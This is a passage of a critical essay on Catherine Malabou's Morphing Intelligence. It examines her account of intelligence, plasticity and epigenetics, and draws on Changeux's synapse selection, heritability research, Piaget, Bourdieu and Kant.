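# Catherine Malabou on epigenetic intelligence and plasticity in Morphing Intelligence

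## The book, its three stages, and what Malabou had meant by plasticity

In *Morphing Intelligence* (2019), the French philosopher Catherine Malabou gives a short history of the modern concept of intelligence, from Victorian studies of hereditary genius to computer chips modelled on brain tissue. Malabou wrote her doctoral thesis on Hegel under Jacques Derrida, the founder of deconstruction. On her Kingston University page, she describes pursuing one concept, plasticity, from Hegel into brain science.

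The book began in May 2015 as three talks in the Wellek Library Lectures, an annual critical theory series at the University of California, Irvine. UC Irvine's notice (2015) gives the talks' title as "Metamorphoses of Intelligence" and presents them as a reply to the philosopher Henri Bergson. The French edition came out in 2017, and Carolyn Shread's English translation in 2019, with a new postscript on artificial intelligence as "the fourth blow to our narcissism".

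Malabou came to intelligence from an older question about how biology relates to the rest of life. She thinks philosophers usually split life in two. *Biological life* is the life of the organism, including its cells, genes, reflexes and other processes that run without anyone's choice. *Symbolic life* is what supposedly can't be reduced to biology, such as meaning, choice and the direction a person gives to her existence. On this view, freedom belongs wholly to symbolic life, and biology limits it. In her essay *One Life Only*, Malabou calls this philosophy's "antibiological bias" and suggests that resistance to political control over living beings might come from the way living beings are made. She argues that there is only one life, in which the biological and the symbolic are intertwined from the start, and that they cross in the brain. Intelligence lies on the same border, because people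 use the word both for a fixed endowment of the brain and for understanding and invention.

### The three metamorphoses

Malabou calls each stage in the history of the concept of intelligence a metamorphosis. In the stage she names *genetic fate*, scientists treat intelligence as a quantity that tests can measure and parents can pass on to their children. This stage runs from Francis Galton's work in the 1860s to the sequencing of the human genome in 2003.

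The next stage, *epigenesis and synaptic simulation*, begins with a change of outlook among biologists in the early twenty-first century. Epigenesis is development in which structure forms step by step instead of being present from the start. Malabou holds that the brain develops largely in this way, so habit, experience and education help form its connections. She also places in this stage the "synaptic" chips that engineers have begun to make, which are processors whose units imitate neurons and the junctions between them. She regards these chips as the computing equivalent of what neurobiologists discovered in the 1980s.

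The last metamorphosis, *the power of automatism*, has not happened yet. An automatism is a process that runs by itself. Malabou expects the rigid border between nature and artifice to disappear and intelligence to become automatic "once and for all". By this she means much more than handing human tasks to robots.

The stages overlap more than the word "metamorphosis" suggests, because Malabou finds early signs of the epigenetic view in the genetic one. She also does not claim that the sequence is progress. Throughout the book, she leaves open whether it gradually frees intelligence or drains it of spirit.

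Galton, the founder of the first stage, was Darwin's cousin and also founded eugenics. He took lists of eminent men, counted how many had relatives famous enough for an obituary in *The Times*, and found fewer of them with each further degree of kinship. He concluded that nature far outweighs nurture. The psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had a kinder purpose. They made the first metric scale of intelligence in 1905 so that the French education ministry could find the pupils who needed special help. British and American psychologists interpreted such scores differently. Charles Spearman held that a single general ability, the *g factor*, lay behind performance on every mental test, and the hereditarians among his successors took it to be largely inborn. Behaviour geneticists later looked for an intelligence gene but never found one, even after the human genome was sequenced.

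Malabou calls g "a scientific hoax", which goes further than her evidence. She relies on Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist and historian of mental testing, who objected that the reasoning is circular, since IQ tests are said to work because they measure g, and g because it legitimates IQ tests. That is a good reason not to treat g as a thing in the head. But g starts from a statistical pattern, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others, and that pattern exists whatever explains it. The missing gene doesn't settle much about heredity either, since there would also be no single gene to find if many genes had small effects. Her history is more convincing on how easily a score turns into a rank. By 1921 Simon, who had built the scale to help struggling children, was commending to the eugenicists the results of Lewis Terman, the American who had adapted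 it.

### Intellect against intelligence

French philosophers distrusted the psychologists' "intelligence" from the beginning and preferred to speak of *intellect*, their name for the faculty of understanding. The word translates Aristotle's *noûs*. It implies no ranking of persons, because the Greeks compared grasping an idea to being present at a spectacle, where spectators do not compete. Immanuel Kant later made the strongest case for keeping the intellect beyond psychology's reach. He called *transcendental* whatever belongs to the conditions that make experience possible and does not derive from experience. If the basic forms of judgement are transcendental, psychologists cannot explain where they come from by observing minds at work, let alone measure them.

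Bergson led this defence from around 1900, when Binet was running a laboratory nearby at the Sorbonne. His argument against measurement is simple and still rather good. One number or body is greater than another because it contains the lesser one, but a strong sensation does not contain a weak one. So what we call differences of degree between states of mind are differences of quality, and mental intensities do not form a series that matches the series of numbers.

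Binet partly agreed. He wrote that nobody can lay intellectual qualities end to end like lengths, and he warned busy doctors not to treat his scale like the automatic weighing machines in railway stations. He still believed that experimenters could study the higher forms of thought rigorously, though Bergson told him this was impossible at a meeting of the Société Française de Philosophie in December 1904.

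In *Creative Evolution*, Bergson also traced intelligence to the needs of living things, which have to adapt, and so have to picture, plan and handle what lies outside them. In his account, this origin makes intelligence good at dealing with solid, separate objects and bad at dealing with anything that flows. Since life flows, intelligence cuts it up and holds the pieces still, so life has produced a faculty that cannot comprehend life. Bergson says we need *intuition* to comprehend it, by which he means instinct that has become disinterested and conscious of itself, and so able to reflect on its object. Malabou comments that the intellect, under the name of intuition, has once again prevailed over intelligence.

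Malabou compares the philosophers who came after Bergson to a *testudo*, the formation in which Roman soldiers advanced under locked shields. In a 1958 text, Georges Canguilhem charged that psychologists measure only the human capacity to become an instrument. Michel Foucault and Giorgio Agamben supplied the concept of biopolitics, the management of populations as living material, which easily accommodated intelligence tests. Martin Heidegger feared a science that treats everything as calculable, including living beings. Malabou presents these criticisms with some sympathy, but remarks that nobody after Bergson offered a truly new argument.

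Malabou uses Freud's term "protective shield", his name for the barrier a psyche keeps up against invaders, to describe philosophers' whole defence against intelligence. She argues that the shield is obsolete because the borders between brain and intellect, machine and intellect, and natural and artificial intelligence have become too fragile to guarantee anything. In her view, philosophers who merely react against intelligence preserve a stupidity of their own.

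She asserts this more than she argues for it, and it changes less than it seems to. She is still about as hostile to the tests as Canguilhem was. Bergson's point about intensity also survives. His claim that a strong feeling does not contain a weak one does not depend on the boundary between brains and machines, so no discovery about chips could refute it. She abandons only the remedy, which was to retreat to an intellect independent of biology and mechanism.

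Malabou finds two charges behind the philosophers' contempt for intelligence. The first is *innatism*, the view that people are born with their intelligence and that it only unfolds. The second is automatism, in the bad sense of mechanical repetition. We call both geniuses and machines intelligent, and in each case, she says, the thing "works by itself" like a motor. She turns to the biology of development to answer the first charge, and to answer the second she has to show that something can run by itself without being stupid. Her guides are the psychologist Jean Piaget and the American philosopher John Dewey, who she thinks were alone in treating intelligence as a scientific question when everyone else offered it as an answer.

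### Plasticity, flexibility and the computer

Malabou had earlier held up a shield of her own. Hers protected the brain, and its name was plasticity.

The word "plasticity" comes from the Greek *plassein*, to mould. In *The Future of Hegel*, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Malabou defined it as "a capacity to receive form and a capacity to produce form". Clay is plastic in the first sense because it takes a shape, while the plastic arts and plastic surgery are plastic in the second because they give one. In *What Should We Do with Our Brain?* (2008; published in French in 2004), she added a more violent sense from *plastique*, the explosive, by which something plastic can also destroy the form it has. Together, these senses make plasticity the power of a thing to change its own form.

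Neuroscientists use "plasticity" for how connections between neurons form in the embryo and the child, how those connections change throughout life, and how the brain repairs itself after injury. The lifelong kind matters most to Malabou's argument. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, tends to grow and work better when its circuit is used often, and to become less effective when it is not. Over the years, a pianist's brain comes to differ from a mathematician's. Her example of repair is Denis Chatelier, who lost both hands in an explosion. Four years later, in January 2000, surgeons in Lyon gave him two new ones. His phantom pains disappeared and he made progress in moving the hands, so Malabou concludes that his brain had integrated them.

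Plasticity covers a range from forms that hold to forms that can still become others, so a plastic thing is not merely soft. In mechanics, a plastic material, unlike an elastic one, cannot return to its original shape after deformation. Marble, for example, keeps the shape it is carved into. At the other extreme, Malabou puts certain skin stem cells, which can turn into nerve or muscle cells and so, as she says, change their destiny.

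*Flexibility* is plasticity without the power to give form; Malabou calls it "plasticity minus its genius". Her examples come from the labour market. A flexible worker on temporary contracts changes hours, tasks and even trades whenever an employer asks. This worker adapts superbly, but others impose every change. A plastic worker could adapt too, but could also refuse, or reshape the job in a way nobody had ordered. In 2004 Malabou complained that many scientific descriptions of plasticity really describe flexibility. They make the brain resemble the ideal employee of a networked company, always ready to adjust, with no boss in sight. By asking what we should do with our brain, she was looking for a way to refuse this demand to adapt.

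The reviewer of that book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wondered what any of this had to do with brains, since someone who did not know we have them could give the same political advice, and noted that Malabou answers this only near the end. The objection is fair. Synapses strengthen with use whether a pianist is practising or a packer is learning a faster drill, and nothing in the mechanism shows that the pianist is giving form while the packer is submitting to it. Malabou's distinction between plasticity and flexibility is a judgement about how people live that she brings to the biology.

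Her claim about computers doesn't depend on the politics. Bergson compared the brain to a central telephone exchange, which connects calls or delays them and adds nothing to what it receives. He could accept this mechanical picture of the brain, despite opposing mechanism, because he did not think the brain produced our representations. Ekin Erkan, in a review of *Morphing Intelligence*, sees the comparison as a forerunner of the computer metaphor, which was dominant from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s.

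Malabou rejected both pictures for the same reason. She argued that the brain and the computer are supposed to share the programme, because thinking is taken to be calculating, and calculating to be carrying out a programme. A programme is usually thought to work from a centre and fix beforehand what the rest will do. The brain has no such centre. Its connections change with its own activity, and its signals have to cross gaps between neurons, where chance plays some part in what gets through. She concluded that the comparison with the computer had "had its day".

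The step about programmes is weak, and Malabou partly saw this at the time. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended the comparison between brain and computer by describing the computer itself as plastic, with fixed wiring but "huge amounts of plasticity thanks to the memory". Malabou liked the description, but said that determining whether such a machine exists was not important for her purposes, and that the general comparison of brain and machine would need another book.

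*Morphing Intelligence* is more or less that book. In the preface, Malabou asks readers to take it as a critique of *What Should We Do with Our Brain?* She writes that she had long believed neuronal plasticity ruled out any comparison between the brain and machines, stating her old view more flatly than she had in 2004. The French subtitle reworks the earlier title, replacing "our brain" with "their blue brain", a reference to Blue Brain, a project in Lausanne to build a synthetic brain.

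## The biological case against fixed intelligence

Before she takes back her contrast between brains and machines, Malabou puts plasticity to work once more, this time against innatism. Her case runs over some twenty pages and she never lays it out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Humans have surprisingly few genes, and nobody has found one for intelligence.
2. So few genes cannot specify the brain's wiring in detail.
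3. Experience selects among the brain's connections, and goes on doing so throughout life.
4. The environment also changes how genes work, and parents can pass some of these changes on.
5. So intelligence is not fixed at birth.

Malabou's conclusion is very plausible, and the claim about experience is its main support. The number of genes supports it much less than she thinks, and the claim about parents is unnecessary.

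### Few genes and no intelligence gene

The Human Genome Project was an international effort, begun in 1990, to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Malabou thinks it ended the genetic determinism it was expected to confirm. In her second chapter she reports that the sequence published in 2001 contained 30,000 genes, only 13,000 more than a fruit fly has, and that genes make up 5 percent of the sequence. She quotes the biologist Henri Atlan, who concluded that DNA sequences do not contain everything, even at the level of molecules and cells.

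These figures are out of date, and her own first chapter already has a better one, 20,000 to 25,000 genes. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) gives the same range and puts the coding sequences at 1.2 percent of the genome. Jean-Pierre Changeux, the French neurobiologist on whom Malabou relies most here, has puzzled for decades over how poorly the number of genes matches the complexity of brains, and the corrected figures make the mismatch harder to explain. A mouse has about as many genes as a person, but it has some 40 million neurons, according to *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions* (Changeux, 2012), while a human brain has at least 87 billion (Malabou says a hundred billion).

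But a puzzle about the number of genes is not evidence that genes matter little. Changeux and colleagues think a small set of changes in gene regulation could explain much of the difference between human brains and those of other primates. For instance, if the cells that produce neurons divide more times, the brain ends up with far more neurons without needing a new kind of gene. They also describe an experiment with rhesus monkeys that carried the human version of MCPH1, a gene that helps control brain size. The monkeys' neurons matured later, and their working memory improved. This suggests that a change in one gene can affect a cognitive ability, though it doesn't make MCPH1 an intelligence gene.

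The failure to find an intelligence gene proves little either, since many genes may each have a small effect. Malabou's own example, IGF-2R, fits that picture. People often called it the intelligence gene after a 1998 study found one version of it in 46 percent of a group with extremely high IQs and 23 percent of a group with average ones. Even if we take this at face value, more than half of the high scorers lacked that version and nearly a quarter of the average scorers had it, so the gene could only have a small effect on a score. Changeux and colleagues draw on the "omnigenic" idea that a substantial fraction of all genes contributes to a complex trait. Geneticists who have searched the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people have since linked test scores to hundreds of variants, whose tiny effects add up.

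Researchers dispute how much genetic differences contribute to differences in intelligence test scores. Twin studies usually attribute about half of the differences in scores to genes, and a larger share among adults. Estimates based directly on DNA are lower, and they tend to fall further when researchers compare siblings, who grew up in the same home. Some geneticists attribute the gap to rare variants that the DNA methods miss, while others think twin studies overstate heredity.

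Even the highest of these estimates would not mean that intelligence is fixed. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. If a country gave all its children the same schooling, the heritability of their reading scores would rise because schooling would no longer contribute to the differences between them, even though the children would still have learned to read at school. Malabou cites the geneticist Richard Lewontin's warning that a heritability figure holds only in a particular context and is never a genetic property of the trait. This is a much better reply to the hereditarians than the number of genes, but she gives it only a few lines.

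### Three meanings of "epigenetic"

Malabou describes biology as shifting from the genetic to the epigenetic after the genome project. Biologists use "epigenetic" for at least three things, and she switches between them without saying so.

The oldest idea in the biological case is epigenesis, or step-by-step development. The physician William Harvey wrote in 1651 that an embryo arises by "the addition of parts budding out from one another". His opponents, the preformationists, held in effect that the body's form is innate.

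The British biologist Conrad Waddington used *epigenetics* to mean the study of how genes and their products interact to produce an organism's *phenotype*, its observable traits. Malabou dates the word to 1940, while Changeux traces this meaning to a 1942 paper. Waddington wanted to explain how inherited information combines with outside events, some of them random, so that members of a species resemble one another but still differ as individuals.

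Most molecular biologists now use "epigenetics" more narrowly, to refer to chemical marks on DNA and on the proteins that package it. These marks affect *gene expression*, the process in which a cell copies a gene into RNA and then, usually, builds a protein from the copy. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA, but a skin cell and a neuron use different parts of it. A chemical tag called a methyl group can keep a gene silent, and the packaging proteins can hold a stretch of DNA so tightly that the cell cannot read it. Neither changes the DNA sequence. Malabou borrows a comparison from the biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb, who liken genes to a written score and what organisms transmit by other routes to a recording of a performance.

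Malabou shifts between two meanings of "epigenetic" when she writes that brain development is largely epigenetic. She has just explained chemical marks on genes, such as methyl groups, but she goes on to describe Changeux's theory that synapses survive or disappear depending on their activity. Changeux and colleagues call the two mechanisms "unrelated", and Changeux complains that molecular biologists "hijacked" the word. He does see a connection between them, because some of the genes his team has studied in the developing rat brain help to regulate the packaging of DNA. Still, evidence that learning changes synapses does not show that it leaves marks on genes, let alone marks that a child could inherit.

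### Do parents pass the marks on?

Malabou's main example of a chemical mark at work is a group of mice that all carry the same version of a gene called agouti, which affects fur colour. Some have dappled brown fur, while others are yellow and more prone to obesity, diabetes and some cancers. The brown mice carry a mark that turns the gene off, and the yellow ones lack it. Brown mothers have a larger proportion of brown young than yellow mothers do, which suggests that a mother can pass on the mark.

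It is a good example of how animals with the same version of a gene can differ in both coat and health. But Malabou offers it to show how deeply animals react to their environment, and in her account the environment plays no part. She names no food, temperature or stress that produced the mark. The case also doesn't involve learning or the brain.

She then argues that epigenetic changes can pass "from one generation of cells to the next", so that heredity is far more than a matter of genes. The word "generation" is misleading here. When a liver cell divides, marks on its DNA help it produce more liver cells, but this is inheritance within one body. For a mark to pass from a parent to a child, it has to be in the egg or sperm and then survive early development, when mammals erase and rewrite most such marks.

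Malabou says in a note that recent research has shown stress and traumatic memory to be heritable in this way in humans. She cites Rachel Yehuda, who studies the descendants of Holocaust survivors, and in particular an interview with Yehuda in the magazine *Tablet*. An interview is weak support for such a large claim, and the research itself remains disputed. Yehuda's samples were small. More importantly, survivors' children usually grow up with their parents, so if their marks differ from other people's, the cause could lie in the egg or sperm or in the womb. It could also lie in a childhood spent with a traumatised parent, and marks that form anew in each childhood are important but not inherited.

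Malabou is a little more careful in her text than in her note, and grants there that epigenetic inheritance is reversible and may last only a limited time. But she also adopts French Wikipedia's definition of behavioural epigenetics as the science of "how the acquired shapes the innate", and says that it totally inverts the old relation between the two. The definition is too strong, because experience that changes how cells use a gene does not change the gene's sequence.

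Molecular biologists also attach less significance to epigenetic marks than Malabou does. Happe (2024), in *Plasticity and/as Race*, notes that epigenetics in humans mostly explains normal and expected development. She reads Malabou as still wanting to develop a politics from its concepts. That project may be worthwhile, but epigenetic mechanisms are an odd symbol of freedom because they reliably guide embryos through normal development.

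Malabou's argument does not depend on epigenetic marks being inherited. Children whose parents can read still have to learn to read. Adults teach them, and each child's brain has to form the necessary connections for itself. Changeux's theory explains how this could happen.

### How activity selects synapses

Changeux published the theory in 1973 with Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin. He presents it as a kind of Darwinism inside the brain, with variation first and selection afterwards. Genes guide growing nerve fibres to roughly the right targets, where the fibres branch and make more synapses than the animal will keep. At this stage a synapse is *labile*, or provisional. It either becomes stable or degenerates and disappears, depending on the activity of the cell it connects to. Some of that activity is spontaneous and some comes from the senses, which account for an important part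 of it after birth.

The junction between nerve and muscle is the simplest case. In a newborn rat, three to five nerve endings meet on a single muscle fibre, and in an adult only one remains. In the 1970s Changeux and his colleague Pierre Benoit interfered with the junction's activity and found that this activity controls how the surplus endings disappear. If the whole junction is silenced, the muscle keeps more endings than it otherwise would. Activity drives the elimination, which is why Changeux likes to say that "to learn is to eliminate".

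In Changeux's mathematical account of this contest, the nerve endings compete for a limited supply of a substance that the muscle fibre has stopped making. Nerve impulses start a reaction inside each ending that turns the substance into a stabilising factor, and the reaction speeds itself up. An ending becomes permanent once the factor passes a threshold. Because the supply is limited and an ending that gets ahead tends to extend its lead, the equations predict that exactly one will win. The substance was hypothetical, and biologists have been slow to identify what determines which ending survives. The review *Mechanisms controlling neuromuscular junction stability* describes the signals that guide nerves to their muscles as well characterised, but reports only a few clues to how particular junctions are selected and stabilised.

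The human brain forms and loses far more synapses than a rat's, over a much longer period. Synapse density in a rat's cortex peaks within weeks of birth, and few synapses disappear afterwards. In humans the number peaks at around three years of age and then falls until puberty. The adult brain weighs five times as much as a newborn's. Malabou understates her own case when she mistakenly writes that most of the brain's connections form before birth. Changeux and colleagues estimate that about half of the adult brain's connections form after birth.

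Good evidence also suggests that genes do not determine the details of the wiring. Changeux describes work on *Poecilia formosa*, a fish that reproduces without fertilisation, so its young can be genetically identical. Researchers used an electron microscope to trace the branches of the same motor neurons in several of these fish. The branches differed between genetically identical fish, and even between the left and right sides of a single fish. Genes cannot explain these differences, and experience is not an obvious explanation either, since both sides of a fish are exposed to much the same conditions. Changeux thinks that chance partly decides which synapses survive. So what we don't inherit need not come from habit or education, though Malabou tends to assume it does.

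The fish all swim the same way, as the 1973 paper predicted in its "variability theorem", which holds that different experiences can leave animals with different connections and the same abilities. This is awkward for Malabou, who moves quickly from the formation of synapses to the formation of intelligence. If very different wirings can support the same behaviour, evidence that experience alters the wiring does not by itself show that it alters abilities.

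Reading helps to close this gap. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a special circuit for it. Yet around 1900 the neurologist Jules Dejerine studied patients who could no longer read after a brain injury but could still write. Changeux takes this as evidence that separate circuits for reading and writing form in childhood. In later experiments, literate and illiterate people repeated real words about equally well, but illiterate people had more trouble with invented ones and did not activate the same brain areas. Brain scans of people who learned to read as adults looked much like those of people who learned as children. Reading isn't intelligence, but it is a strong example for Malabou because it is a mental ability that nobody has at birth, that depends on the brain, and that teaching produces even in adults.

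### What is hard to change later

Animal experiments support the idea that selection continues in adult life. *Experience modifies the synaptome architecture in the developing and adult mouse brain*, a recent study, mapped 37 subtypes of synapse across more than a hundred brain regions. Richer surroundings or the loss of sight in one eye changed the mix of synapses over much of the brain, and experience had such effects in both young and mature mice.

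Some brain circuits have *critical periods*, stretches of early life in which experience shapes them far more easily than it does afterwards. These periods limit the claim that Huzaifa Omair Siddiqi, reviewing the book for The Wire, took Malabou to be making, that the structure of the brain "can be transformed and moulded at any time". *Silent Synapse-Based Mechanisms of Critical Period Plasticity* proposes that "innate" synapses form a rudimentary working network before a critical period begins, and that experience then refines the connections through synapses of another kind. On this model, experience always acts on an existing network, and what it stores in those early years becomes the basis for later learning.

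Malabou quotes Changeux, who suggests that a social or cultural trace can mark the brain more deeply than a genetic alteration, because development often compensates for the alteration. She rightly takes this as support for the power of culture, but she understates what it implies about fixed intelligence. If it is true, a bad childhood could limit someone more firmly than an unlucky gene, and a good deal of intelligence might be fixed by the age of ten, though not at birth.

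Genes also affect the selection of synapses. Changeux notes that several mutations linked to autism lie in genes that help to form and stabilise synapses, and that the mutation behind fragile X syndrome, an inherited intellectual disability, also disrupts this process. Although experience may determine which synapses remain, people can inherit differences in the mechanisms of selection.

Malabou accepts that heredity matters. She adopts Changeux's idea of a "genetic envelope", the inherited limits within which experience shapes the brain. The envelope includes the brain's main anatomical structures and their locations, many of which humans share with other species. She also says that biology has not entered an age of "pure constructivism", in which development could build anything. The influence of heredity is therefore no objection to her argument, which succeeds against its actual target,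 the view that heredity determines the outcome of development.

Malabou goes further when she turns to evolution. Changeux describes the brain as an untidy product of history, in which a growing cortex folded itself around older structures without a plan or an ideal design. Malabou concludes that intelligence consists of dispositions that are "exposed, fragile, open, and contingent". They are certainly contingent, but that doesn't make them open, since the human spine is also an accident of evolution and practice can't rearrange it.

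Synapse selection does not fully establish the idea Malabou most wants to defend, that intelligence forms itself, because nerve endings in a rat's leg go through the same selection without making the leg intelligent. She needs an account of what a developing mind does with its experience. She finds one in Piaget, who compared the growth of intelligence to the growth of an embryo long before genome sequencing.

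## Intelligence as self-formation in Piaget and Bourdieu

Malabou reaches Piaget through the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who bases thinking in the body without treating the ability to think as a fixed endowment. In *Pascalian Meditations* (1997), Bourdieu complains that philosophers leave the body out of their accounts of thought. He uses the term *conditionability* for "a natural capacity to acquire non-natural, arbitrary capacities", and Malabou takes this as a definition of intelligence.

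An accent is a simple example. A baby can learn to speak like people in Glasgow or like people in Marseille, and nothing in her biology favours either. Within a few years she has one of these accents, and it feels as natural to her as her walk. Malabou says that an organism with this capacity, conditionability, can "produce itself as second nature". Because Bourdieu thought that learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others, Malabou identifies conditionability with the plasticity of the brain.

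She also says that Bourdieu foresaw the epigenetic view of intelligence. But Changeux had published his theory of how activity selects synapses 24 years before *Pascalian Meditations*, and Bourdieu was drawing on neurobiology that already existed.

Conditionability lets a person form a *habitus*, Bourdieu's term for the lasting dispositions to perceive, judge and act that people acquire by living in a society and carry in their bodies. Someone who has lived among certain regularities since birth builds them into her ways of thinking. The world then usually makes sense to her at once, because she understands it with structures she took from it.

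Bourdieu argues that people's vulnerability is why they learn these structures so thoroughly. In a play on words borrowed from Heidegger, he writes that "we are disposed because we are exposed". A body can be hurt, frightened or killed, so people have to take the world seriously and can't watch it as a spectacle. What they learn under this pressure becomes a readiness to act.

The habitus explains how a society shapes a person's body, but not how intelligence forms itself. The child in Glasgow, for example, didn't give herself her accent. In Malabou's terms, the habitus mainly shows the capacity to receive form, which is only half of plasticity. She says that its basis in the brain protects the independence of intelligence more than it obstructs it. But she gives little reason to think so, and Bourdieu's sociology is largely about people whose dispositions keep them in their social position.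 Malabou grants that there is no habitus without social determinism, and her third chapter returns to how power captures habits. Piaget helps her more, because the children he describes work out things they haven't absorbed from other people.

### Assimilation, accommodation and equilibration

Piaget wrote his doctoral thesis on molluscs before he turned to children, and he always treated thinking as something organisms do. He saw intelligence as the end point of a development that psychologists had to explain, rather than as a gift they could start from to explain what people can do.

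Piaget's basic unit is the *schema* (plural *schemata*), a pattern of action or thought that someone can apply to new cases. A baby who can grasp a rattle has a schema for grasping. When she picks up a spoon, she takes it into this schema, which Piaget calls *assimilation*. The spoon is thinner than the rattle, so she also has to adjust her grip, which he calls *accommodation*. He thought all behaviour involves both. When a child's schemata don't work for what she meets, she has to reorganise them, and the new arrangement can handle more than the old one. Piaget calls this continuing recovery of balance *equilibration*.

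One of Piaget's experiments, which Malabou does not discuss, illustrates such a change. In the version he describes in *Genetic Psychology and Epistemology*, a child puts a blue bead into glass A with one hand while putting a red bead into an identical glass, B, with the other. Once the glasses hold equal numbers, she pours the beads from B into a taller, narrower glass, C. Young children say that C has more beads than A because the beads come up higher, or fewer because the glass is narrow. At around six or seven, they begin to say that the number must be the same.

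Both the younger and the older children know that nobody has added or removed a bead, and the younger ones dodged the question when Piaget asked them where the extra beads had come from. So this knowledge can't explain the difference between the two groups, although the older children often cite it as a reason. They also say that you could pour the beads back into B, which is more revealing because it shows that they can now undo the pouring in their heads. Piaget calls this *reversibility*, and he calls an action that someone can perform and reverse in thought an *operation*. Addition becomes an operation when a child understands that subtraction undoes it.

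This is much closer to self-formation than an accent is. The younger child already knows the relevant fact, and she comes to see what follows from it by reorganising her own thinking. She also stops relying on how high the beads reach. Piaget held that behaviour becomes more intelligent as the route between a person and an object becomes less direct, and Malabou uses this against Bergson. She argues that abstraction continues life beyond the reach of perception and touch, rather than turning away from it.

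Malabou is less faithful to Piaget when she says that the development of intelligence has no end date. He does describe its equilibrium as "mobile", and he cares more about the process than about any state it reaches. But in a passage she quotes herself, he says that psychological development ends in adulthood, with the adult mind as its final form of equilibrium. The most likely way to reconcile these statements is that adults keep meeting new problems and restoring their equilibrium, but with operations that no longer change much. That would support lifelong learning, but not an intelligence that keeps transforming itself throughout life.

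Piaget's interest in operations also explains his view of intelligence tests. He granted that they give a quick and convenient estimate of a person's general level, but said they measure only the "yield" of intelligence and miss the operations that produce it. If two children both answer that glasses A and C hold the same number of beads, a test would give each a point, even if one guessed and the other understood that the numbers must be equal. Piaget used questionnaires and looked for stages too, but as Malabou reads him, he wanted to understand mistakes, not to rank the people who made them.

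### Constructing what is a priori

Malabou's hardest claim is that intelligence gradually constructs the logical structure of judgement, even though this structure is *a priori*, or independent of experience. This sounds contradictory, because logic that a child constructs through her actions seems to depend on experience, while logic that was already there would not need to be constructed.

Malabou puts the claim in two ways that don't quite agree. In her introduction, she says the structure is already given but must still unfold, which is uncomfortably close to the innatism she is attacking. In her second chapter, she says Piaget explains how a child adapts to logic and comes to accept the need for it, not how logic itself forms. This is clearer, but it makes logic sound like an outside demand to which the child submits, and Malabou used to call such submission flexibility.

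Piaget offers a better solution in another example, which Malabou does not use. A child counts ten pebbles, rearranges them, counts again and finds that there are still ten. She needs the pebbles to discover this, but in Piaget's view she is learning how her own acts of arranging and counting fit together, because the order and the number come from those acts. A pebble's weight, by contrast, belongs to the pebble. After the age of seven or eight, she no longer needs to check that ten things remain ten in any order, but she still has to weigh a new pebble to find out its weight.

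For Piaget, a child can construct logic through experience without taking it from the objects she handles. He placed himself between "structuralism without genesis", which treats the forms of thought as having no history, and "genesis without structures", which treats the mind as a collection of experiences. He thought each new structure develops out of an earlier one, beginning with the simple co-ordinations of a baby's movements. "A priori" then describes how a child uses logic once she has it. She judges experience by it and no longer tests it against experience.

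### Before Tomorrow and the growth of the categories

Malabou had already tried to give the a priori a history, drawing on Kant. Kant held that people can't experience a world of objects without certain basic concepts, such as cause, which he called *categories*. Since he thought nobody learns them from experience, he had to explain why the objects of experience fit them. In paragraph 27 of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he wrote of a system, "as it were", of the epigenesis of pure reason. He rejected the idea that experience produces the categories, which he likened to the spontaneous generation of life from dead matter, and the idea that a creator implanted them in us and matched them to the world, which he likened to preformation.

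Malabou (2016) builds the whole of *Before Tomorrow* on this phrase. She finds support in a 1790 text where Kant denies that any of our representations are innate. He says that the mind acquires even its most basic forms, but brings them out of itself rather than taking them from objects. But he adds almost immediately that something in us must make these forms arise in this way and no other, and that this, at least, is innate.

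Malabou goes further than Kant and claims that the transcendental itself "grows, develops, transforms, and evolves". Her main evidence is his later *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, where he finds that mechanical causes are not enough to make sense of living things. She concludes that the encounter with life forces reason to modify its categories. In *Plasticity* (2022), she reprints an essay that ends with an imaginary dialogue. One speaker asks whether the transcendental is in the brain, and the other replies "Yes, exactly" and admits to being inauthentically Kantian.

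The admission is wise, because Kant treated purpose as a guide for studying organisms and did not add it to the list of categories. Even if his view of reason changed between 1781 and 1790, that would be a change in one philosopher's theory, not in how people think. Piaget's studies of children are better evidence that the forms of thought develop, because he could observe that development directly.

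Miroshnichenko (2018), in *Enacting the Contingency*, is sympathetic to the book but thinks Malabou is wrong to locate the transcendental in the brain. Philosophers who see the mind as embodied hold that thinking also involves the rest of the body and its surroundings. *Morphing Intelligence* is less open to this objection because Malabou there follows Bourdieu in treating the union of brain and body, within a society, as the original site of intelligence.

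### Does the origin of logic explain its validity?

Explaining how people come to reason logically does not explain why logic is valid. Piaget asked children of eight or nine about two brass bars and a lead ball. They accepted that bar A weighed the same as bar B, and they found by weighing that B weighed the same as the ball. When he asked whether A weighed as much as the ball, they calmly said that the lead would be heavier this time, because lead always is. A year or so later, they would probably have answered correctly. We can explain both answers by the child's development, but that explanation doesn't establish which one is right.

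Piaget accepted this limit. In *Genetic Epistemology* (1968), he leaves it to logicians and specialists to judge whether one state of knowledge is higher than another, while psychologists explain how people get from the lower to the higher. *Mathematical Epistemology and Psychology* (1974), which he wrote with the logician Evert Beth, likewise confines psychology to questions of fact. He resisted separating norms from facts completely, because he thought we can discover the norms of a science only by studying how it really develops. But finding out which norms scientists follow doesn't show that those norms are good.

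Malabou gives much the same answer in *Morphing Intelligence*. She says that there are no errors in logic itself, so when people reason badly the errors are psychological, and psychologists can study them without questioning logic. I think this answer works, but it narrows her claim. On this account, intelligence constructs only a person's grasp of logic, and the validity of logic does not depend on that construction.

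*Before Tomorrow* is more open to objection, because there the categories themselves develop. In a review of the book, Christopher Watkin asks why this development should lead towards truth and not merely towards survival. Even if it did lead to truth, he adds, we could only check this with the faculties in question, like someone who checks a watch against the time it has just shown. This second objection also applies to people who believe in innate categories, since they too have to use reason to defend reason. The question about survival is harder for Malabou. *Tomorrow's Imperative* (Henricus, 2019) records her saying in an interview that the transcendental gives us access to a changing world and does not limit it. But that assumes the access is reliable, which Watkin doubts.

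### Is the mind really like an embryo?

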